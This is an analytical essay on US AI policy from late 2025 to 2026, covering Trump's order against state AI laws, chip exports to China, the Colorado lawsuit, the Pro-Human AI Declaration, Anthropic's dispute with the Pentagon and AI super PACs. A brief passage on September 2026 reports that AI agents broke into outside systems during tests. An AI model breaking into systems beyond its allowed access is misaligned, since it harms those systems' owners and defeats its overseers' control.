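Trump signed the order on December 11, with Sacks and Cruz beside him. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept the draft's mechanisms and gave Sacks a slightly larger role in them.

| Task | Sacks's role in the draft | Sacks's role in the signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against states | One of four advisers | Same |
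| List of state AI laws | One of four advisers | Same |
| Broadband money | None | None |
| Other federal grants | None | Only named adviser |
| FCC disclosure standard | Only named adviser | Same |
| FTC policy statement | Only named adviser | Same |
| Proposed federal law | Joint author with the head of legislative affairs | Joint author with the science and technology assistant |

Trump argued for one national standard on the grounds that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond their own borders. As an example of bias, he cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make models give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. The first reason is the strongest, but the order only asked Sacks and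 Kratsios to recommend a standard to Congress and did not create one.

The new text was also more conciliatory. It dropped the draft's attacks on California's AI safety law and on the "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" that the draft had blamed for such laws. It promised that a national framework would protect children and respect copyright, and it told Sacks and Kratsios not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or rules on states' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits or the threats to funding, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children or consumers. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the Governor of California, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

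### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Sacks's hope that the world would run on American technology was also relevant to a dispute over chip exports. Nguyen's August 2025 article *Trump screwed over Nvidia's Chinese sales, then let them happen* discussed a deal under which Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China. She saw the deal as an example of how Trump usually bargains, breaking a promise and then resuming negotiations once the other side offers more. In December, Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

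Nguyen asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, about the decision in The Verge's January 2026 article *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Sullivan had restricted such sales in 2022. He argued that China had enough money, electricity and talent for AI and lacked only chips. With American chips, Chinese companies could also build data centres abroad and serve their models to the rest of the world, which would defeat Sacks's aim. Nvidia had warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money, but its market value had since risen from under $400 billion to several trillion. Sullivan expected China to use Nvidia's chips until it could make its own and then push Nvidia out, as he thought it was doing to Tesla.

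Sullivan had run an exercise in the White House on an AI race with China, and Nguyen asked whether it had included a case in which companies' interests drove policy. He said his team had not considered that the United States might drop its own export controls, and called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

Sullivan was defending his own policy, and Nguyen mostly did not challenge him. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* gives the administration's reasoning. China had told companies to stop buying an earlier, weaker chip, and some officials thought this helped Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. They hoped that better chips would keep Chinese developers using American products. Nguyen also wrote that America's "most advanced chips" were "flooding" into China, but the H200 was not the most advanced, and Semafor reported that the White House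 still hoped China would let it in.

### Sacks's exit and the testing of new models

Sacks left his post in March 2026. By May the White House, after a year of opposing regulation, was preparing to have the government examine the most powerful AI models before their release. Reporters attributed the reversal partly to the departure of Sacks, who had been the main opponent of regulation in the White House. They also cited Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and other countries making rules that American companies would have to follow anyway.

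Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft of the new order. The draft fits the first explanation best. Nearly all of it concerned cybersecurity. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It did not mention foreign rules, but a president who wanted to look strong would have been unlikely to cite them.

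The draft also gives some support to the third explanation. It did not mention Sacks's old job, but it gave roles to NIST and CISA, two of the bodies whose absence Nguyen had noted in November.

On May 21, Trump refused to sign the order. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that Sacks had spoken to Trump the night before and argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Fortune's *David Sacks* page lists a headline from the next day crediting "tech billionaires" with changing Trump's mind. Politico also reported a more trivial reason, that the leading chief executives could not come to the ceremony and planned to send deputies. Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders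 had written to Trump in favour of the order.

Trump's stated reason closely matches what Sacks reportedly told him, so Sacks's influence is the most likely explanation, although the executives' absence may have made it easier to cancel. This weakens the claim that Sacks's departure had changed policy, because he could still reach Trump after leaving the post. Nguyen's November analysis had focused on the powers the draft gave Sacks's office, but those powers turned out to matter less than his access to the president.

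Sacks delayed the policy, but Trump later signed another order on AI. Many commentators welcomed that order as a cautious step towards regulating risk. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued instead that Trump was still governing through broad discretion and alliances with companies rather than public rules that courts can review. A lawsuit by an ethics group gives this criticism some weight. According to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, the group accused the administration of withholding records about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models.

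### The December order in court

Bullock had predicted in November 2025 that the order's main legal arguments would fail. The first was that state AI laws interfere with trade between states. The Tech Policy Press article *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* repeated Transformer's observation that Andreessen Horowitz had recently made a similar argument. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours local businesses over those from other states. A test from a 1970 case can also defeat a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thought judges would leave that comparison to state legislators when the law concerned safety.

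He was equally doubtful about the FCC. Its powers cover telecommunications and information services, and existing rulings put AI systems in neither category. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, had called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

Bullock took the threat to funding more seriously. He estimated that more than $21 billion in broadband money was at risk, about half of the programme. A federal court had recently stopped the Transportation Department from making its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, so states might well win a similar case. But they could wait years for the money, and poorer rural states might give up their AI laws rather than wait. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, had told Nguyen that California might ignore the threat.

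None of these arguments had been properly tested by mid-2026. The case that came closest was in Colorado, where Musk's xAI sued on April 9 over the law Trump had singled out. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on April 24. It claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial and other groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not use the commerce argument.

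The department did not mention Trump's order or the task force, though the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the order could well have prompted the move. The Commerce Department had still not published its list of objectionable state laws, due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, but Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) describes its role as coordinating cases involving AI, not suing states over their laws.

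Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Colorado law until the court could rule on xAI's request to block it. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the delay, so this was not a federal victory. Meanwhile, Colorado legislators worked on a weaker version that would drop compulsory bias audits and take effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The lawsuit may have hurried them, but the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had wanted to get rid of the original law long before the suit was filed.

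ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June 14, found no indication that the White House had enforced the order by suing a state or withholding money. That is consistent with the Colorado case if joining a company's lawsuit does not count as suing a state. The order had not discouraged legislators either. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some of them from Republicans, and an Illinois bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers passed almost unanimously. Legislators had dropped some broader proposals, but the report attributed this to governors who thought them too hard on the industry.

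## AI safety advocates, industry money and the 2026 elections

At NatCon, Toscano had wanted conservatives to work with labour unions. Four months later, in early January 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research and advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited about 90 people to a closed conference on AI at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. They included union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics, progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived.

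Nguyen described the meeting in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), published on March 4, the same day the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI had held a more optimistic conference in 2017 at Asilomar, California, and Altman and Musk were among those who endorsed its 23 principles. This time the organisers invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies dominate other meetings through their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, said that only the US government could have restrained the companies, and that it was now backing them.

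Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly the guests agreed. Even the least popular clause won approval from 94% of them. That figure is less remarkable given that the institute had chosen the guests and, according to its announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition had written the text at several workshops and went to New Orleans to ratify it.

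### What the Declaration asks for

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, protection of family and childhood, individual liberty, and companies' accountability. Its most far-reaching clause would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories also want:

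- an off-switch for powerful systems, and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones
- tests of chatbots, before release, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts
- labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work
- no legal personhood for AI
- legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children

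A legislature could turn most of those into law. Other clauses are so general that almost anybody could sign them, such as one saying that AI development should prioritise "solving real problems". This helps explain the range of people who signed, including Bannon, Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Barack Obama. The list has since grown to more than 900 people and 313 organisations, and now includes at least one prominent industry figure, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

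The Verge corrected Nguyen's article. Using information from the institute, she had listed the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, as a signatory. The actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, which endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles. It published its own statement, which puts workers at the centre of AI policy and warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

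FLI also commissioned a poll from Tavern Research. Nguyen reported that support ranged from 69% for preventing monopolies and concentrated control to 80% for keeping humans in charge and protecting children, families and communities. Javorsky told her that this validated the conference's work. But FLI was paying to test its own principles, and some of the wording was hard to disagree with. On the Declaration's website, the institute reports that the 1,004 likely voters polled preferred "humans in charge" to fast, lightly regulated AI by eight to one. The finding that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe is more useful, because it concerns a specific policy with an obvious downside.

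Nguyen interviewed only people who supported the Declaration. One of them, Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, could not foresee either political side opposing it. Nguyen was more doubtful about what the Declaration could achieve and wrote that the coalition's agreement was "not easily translated into elections". As a charity, FLI could not campaign for candidates, but it could spend up to $8 million on advertisements about AI in five states.

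Allen's own group, Humans First, soon struggled to keep such an alliance together. It brought left and right together at a New York church in March. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks attacked the group online as "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A month later, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Its members could still support the Declaration, but they had given up trying to run a joint organisation with the left.

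### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Nguyen was interviewing people about New Orleans, Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department over some of the same issues. The company, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The contract incorporated Anthropic's acceptable use rules. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

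Nguyen and her colleague Hayden Field explained the dispute in *Inside Anthropic's existential negotiations with the Pentagon*. The Verge published the article on February 24, the morning of a meeting between Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An unnamed source told them that the company refused only two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The source said the technology was not ready for weapons with no human involved, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do.

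Hegseth's department threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could force defence contractors to stop using Claude. According to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, no American company had ever received that label, which was meant for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon based its argument on democratic authority. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, objected to a private company restricting how the government used technology. Nguyen acknowledged that this was a serious argument, though she thought Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, had made it better than anyone at the Pentagon. The Pentagon also pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on national security at FLI, defended Anthropic by saying that its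 limits matched Pentagon directives still in force, so the company was asking only for what the government had already accepted in principle.

If both sides were right about the existing rules, they were arguing about who would enforce them. Anthropic's terms let the company object to a use it thought improper, whereas "any lawful use" left that judgement to the government, which can rewrite its own directives. The overlap was also smaller than Chaudhry suggested, because the weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room for autonomous weapons than Anthropic did.

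In her newsletter that week, *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive* (2026), Nguyen looked at the Pentagon's weak bargaining position. A Biden-era memorandum required the department to keep at least two leading AI developers cleared for classified work, but only Anthropic had been cleared. The department cleared Musk's Grok the night before the meeting, although defence officials considered it less reliable. Nguyen concluded that the Pentagon could not easily do without Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) later supported her conclusion, reporting that some government leaders privately still wanted the company's models for warfare and cyber defence. Nguyen also described OpenAI as not close to a deal for classified work, but the company announced one with the Pentagon within days.

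On Friday, February 27, Trump threatened Anthropic on social media, and about an hour and a half later Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That night the United States attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Wall Street Journal reported that military commands had used Claude-powered intelligence tools during the operation.

In *AI is now part of the culture wars — and real wars* (2026), Nguyen argued that the dispute had never been about a real security risk. The use of Claude in Iran supports her if the risk was espionage or sabotage, which the Pentagon had not alleged, but it does not address the Pentagon's worry that a supplier might one day refuse a lawful order. Nguyen also read Trump's post as an opening for negotiation that Hegseth had closed too soon, since Trump often threatens people and then praises them a few weeks later. That did not happen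 here. Anthropic sued, and in June the administration imposed export controls on two of its models. The company then withdrew both from the public worldwide, saying it could not identify foreign users in real time, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The column offers little evidence for the culture war in its title, but Nguyen's other articles offer more. She and Field reported that the Pentagon and friendly media were calling Anthropic "woke", and that Hegseth's memo had attacked diversity programmes alongside restrictions on AI. Allen told her that people on the right thought of Grok as "based", an approving term, and of Anthropic as "woke", a distinction he found meaningless. So partisans had begun to sort AI companies into friends and enemies, but they had not divided along party lines over regulation, as the signatures of Bannon and Weingarten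 on one document showed that same week.

Nguyen relied heavily on FLI in this period. She quoted Chaudhry in both the February report and the Iran column, and called the institute "nonpartisan". It works with both parties but also campaigns for limits on AI, and an independent specialist in military law would have been a better judge of Anthropic's case.

### The super PACs

Anthropic had meanwhile started spending on elections, giving $20 million early in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The company said that AI policy would soon affect nearly all of public life and that it did not "want to sit on the sidelines", according to Futurism.

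Its main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation. The group's donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The super PAC had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

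In *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections* (May 2026), Nguyen argued that these groups had acquired their own political reputations. Leading the Future had started as an ordinary super PAC, with several rich donors who shared policy goals. Then Meta set up separate AI super PACs, which Nguyen took as a sign that its interests differed from those donors' interests. People increasingly saw Leading the Future as OpenAI's vehicle, and Anthropic's donation to the other side strengthened that impression.

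She also described Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit with $100 million that Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser, ran with the approval of Sacks. It aimed to promote Trump's AI agenda, including against Republican candidates with populist leanings. The law does not require the group to disclose its donors, so Nguyen could not say who funded it. Citing The New York Times, she wrote that Republicans distrusted Leading the Future because it helped both parties, and she speculated that Budowich's group might attack it to please Trump. Her description of the group's aims fits the wider split on the right, since the group gave the tech right a fund to use against MAGA populists in Republican contests.

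### Alex Bores's primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores was a candidate. Bores, a state assembly member who had worked in the tech industry, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced AI models. New York enacted a version in 2025. Leading the Future made Bores its top target.

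Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. In May he challenged Leading the Future to a debate, but it declined to comment. During a candidates' debate in June, a group supporting him ran an advertisement in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors" (Fortune, 2026). Bores told the audience that he was "terrifying" to those donors. Leading the Future accused Public First, the Anthropic-funded network backing Bores, of "doomerism", an exaggerated fear of AI.

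Nguyen previewed the vote on June 23 in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (2026). Bores lost that night to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, 39.1% to 35%. Groups supporting Bores had spent $19.26 million, and Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million against him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of The Verge's report on the result.

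The Verge called the contest a draw in *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), because the attacks had also made Bores better known. That seems generous to Bores, since his side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. But Leading the Future can't claim much credit for the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent on the whole race. Axios reported that Lasher had co-sponsored AI legislation himself, so voters had not chosen an opponent of regulation. If Leading the Future wanted to deter other politicians from writing laws like the RAISE Act, a four-point defeat for a candidate who had become nationally known was a weak deterrent.

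Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* quotes Theodore Schleifer of The New York Times, who called the super PACs' duel "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Nguyen went further, suggesting that companies were using super PACs to attack their corporate rivals and that the candidate was "in some ways, incidental".

Her description fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic gave company money and announced it, while Nguyen named OpenAI's president and several of its investors as donors, but not OpenAI itself. Andreessen Horowitz also had many other investments that regulation could affect, and its own reasons to oppose state laws. Nguyen was careful to write that people had come to view Leading the Future as OpenAI's vehicle, a claim about its reputation.

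Some of the money for Bores came from a donor who doesn't seem to be a proxy for Anthropic. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded only by the technology billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million to help Bores, according to The Downballot's *Why the first American pope just showed up in a campaign ad*. The group then spent almost $1 million on Manny Rutinel, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the Colorado AI law that xAI was challenging in court.

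One piece of evidence supports the idea of a corporate feud. Schleifer reports in *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War* that the two main groups supported the same candidates in some races but refused to cooperate, and that one pressed members of Congress to keep away from the other. People who cared only about policy would have had little reason to do that. But the candidate himself mattered in the Bores race. Leading the Future attacked Bores because he had written a law that its donors disliked, and the other side defended him for the same reason. The two camps had a real disagreement about regulation, and a bitter commercial rivalry made the fight worse.

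### The autumn of 2026

Nguyen returned from leave in June to a Washington she compared to a room on fire. The title of her first column back, The Verge's *The future of AI regulation is courting the strangest, most anxious bedfellows*, also fit the months that followed, which other reporters covered.

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity, and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI, its supposed opponent in super PAC spending, both promised to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", but on September 29 he signed an accord with leading AI executives on the safety of advanced models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)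 describes these measures as voluntary. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through Congress.

Trump invited the companies to take part in the accord, whereas FLI had kept them out of its meeting in New Orleans. FLI's Declaration rejects "industry self-regulation" for highly autonomous systems, but the accord left safety advocates with a promise they could not enforce. Still, Trump signed it within a month of calling the danger a hoax, which suggests that he no longer thought he could ignore it. The companies' pledges also complicate Nguyen's account from May, since Anthropic and OpenAI could agree to slow down even though their allies had spent the year on opposite sides of election campaigns.

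Democrats prepared for power by putting forward competing AI proposals. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and the new Congress. The Democrats then won both houses.

Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well. It did not find that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the groups' results may owe much to the national swing. Win rates are also a crude measure of what the money achieved. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, told Fortune in June that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win anyway.

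Voters were worried about AI but trusted neither party to deal with it. In an October survey cited by Schneier on Security, 84% said AI threatened American workers, but voters were split after the election over which party would control the technology better. The blog blamed Democratic leaders for having no compelling plan, though they had many separate proposals, as Hashim and Irwin had shown. Transformer said strong AI legislation was now much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.
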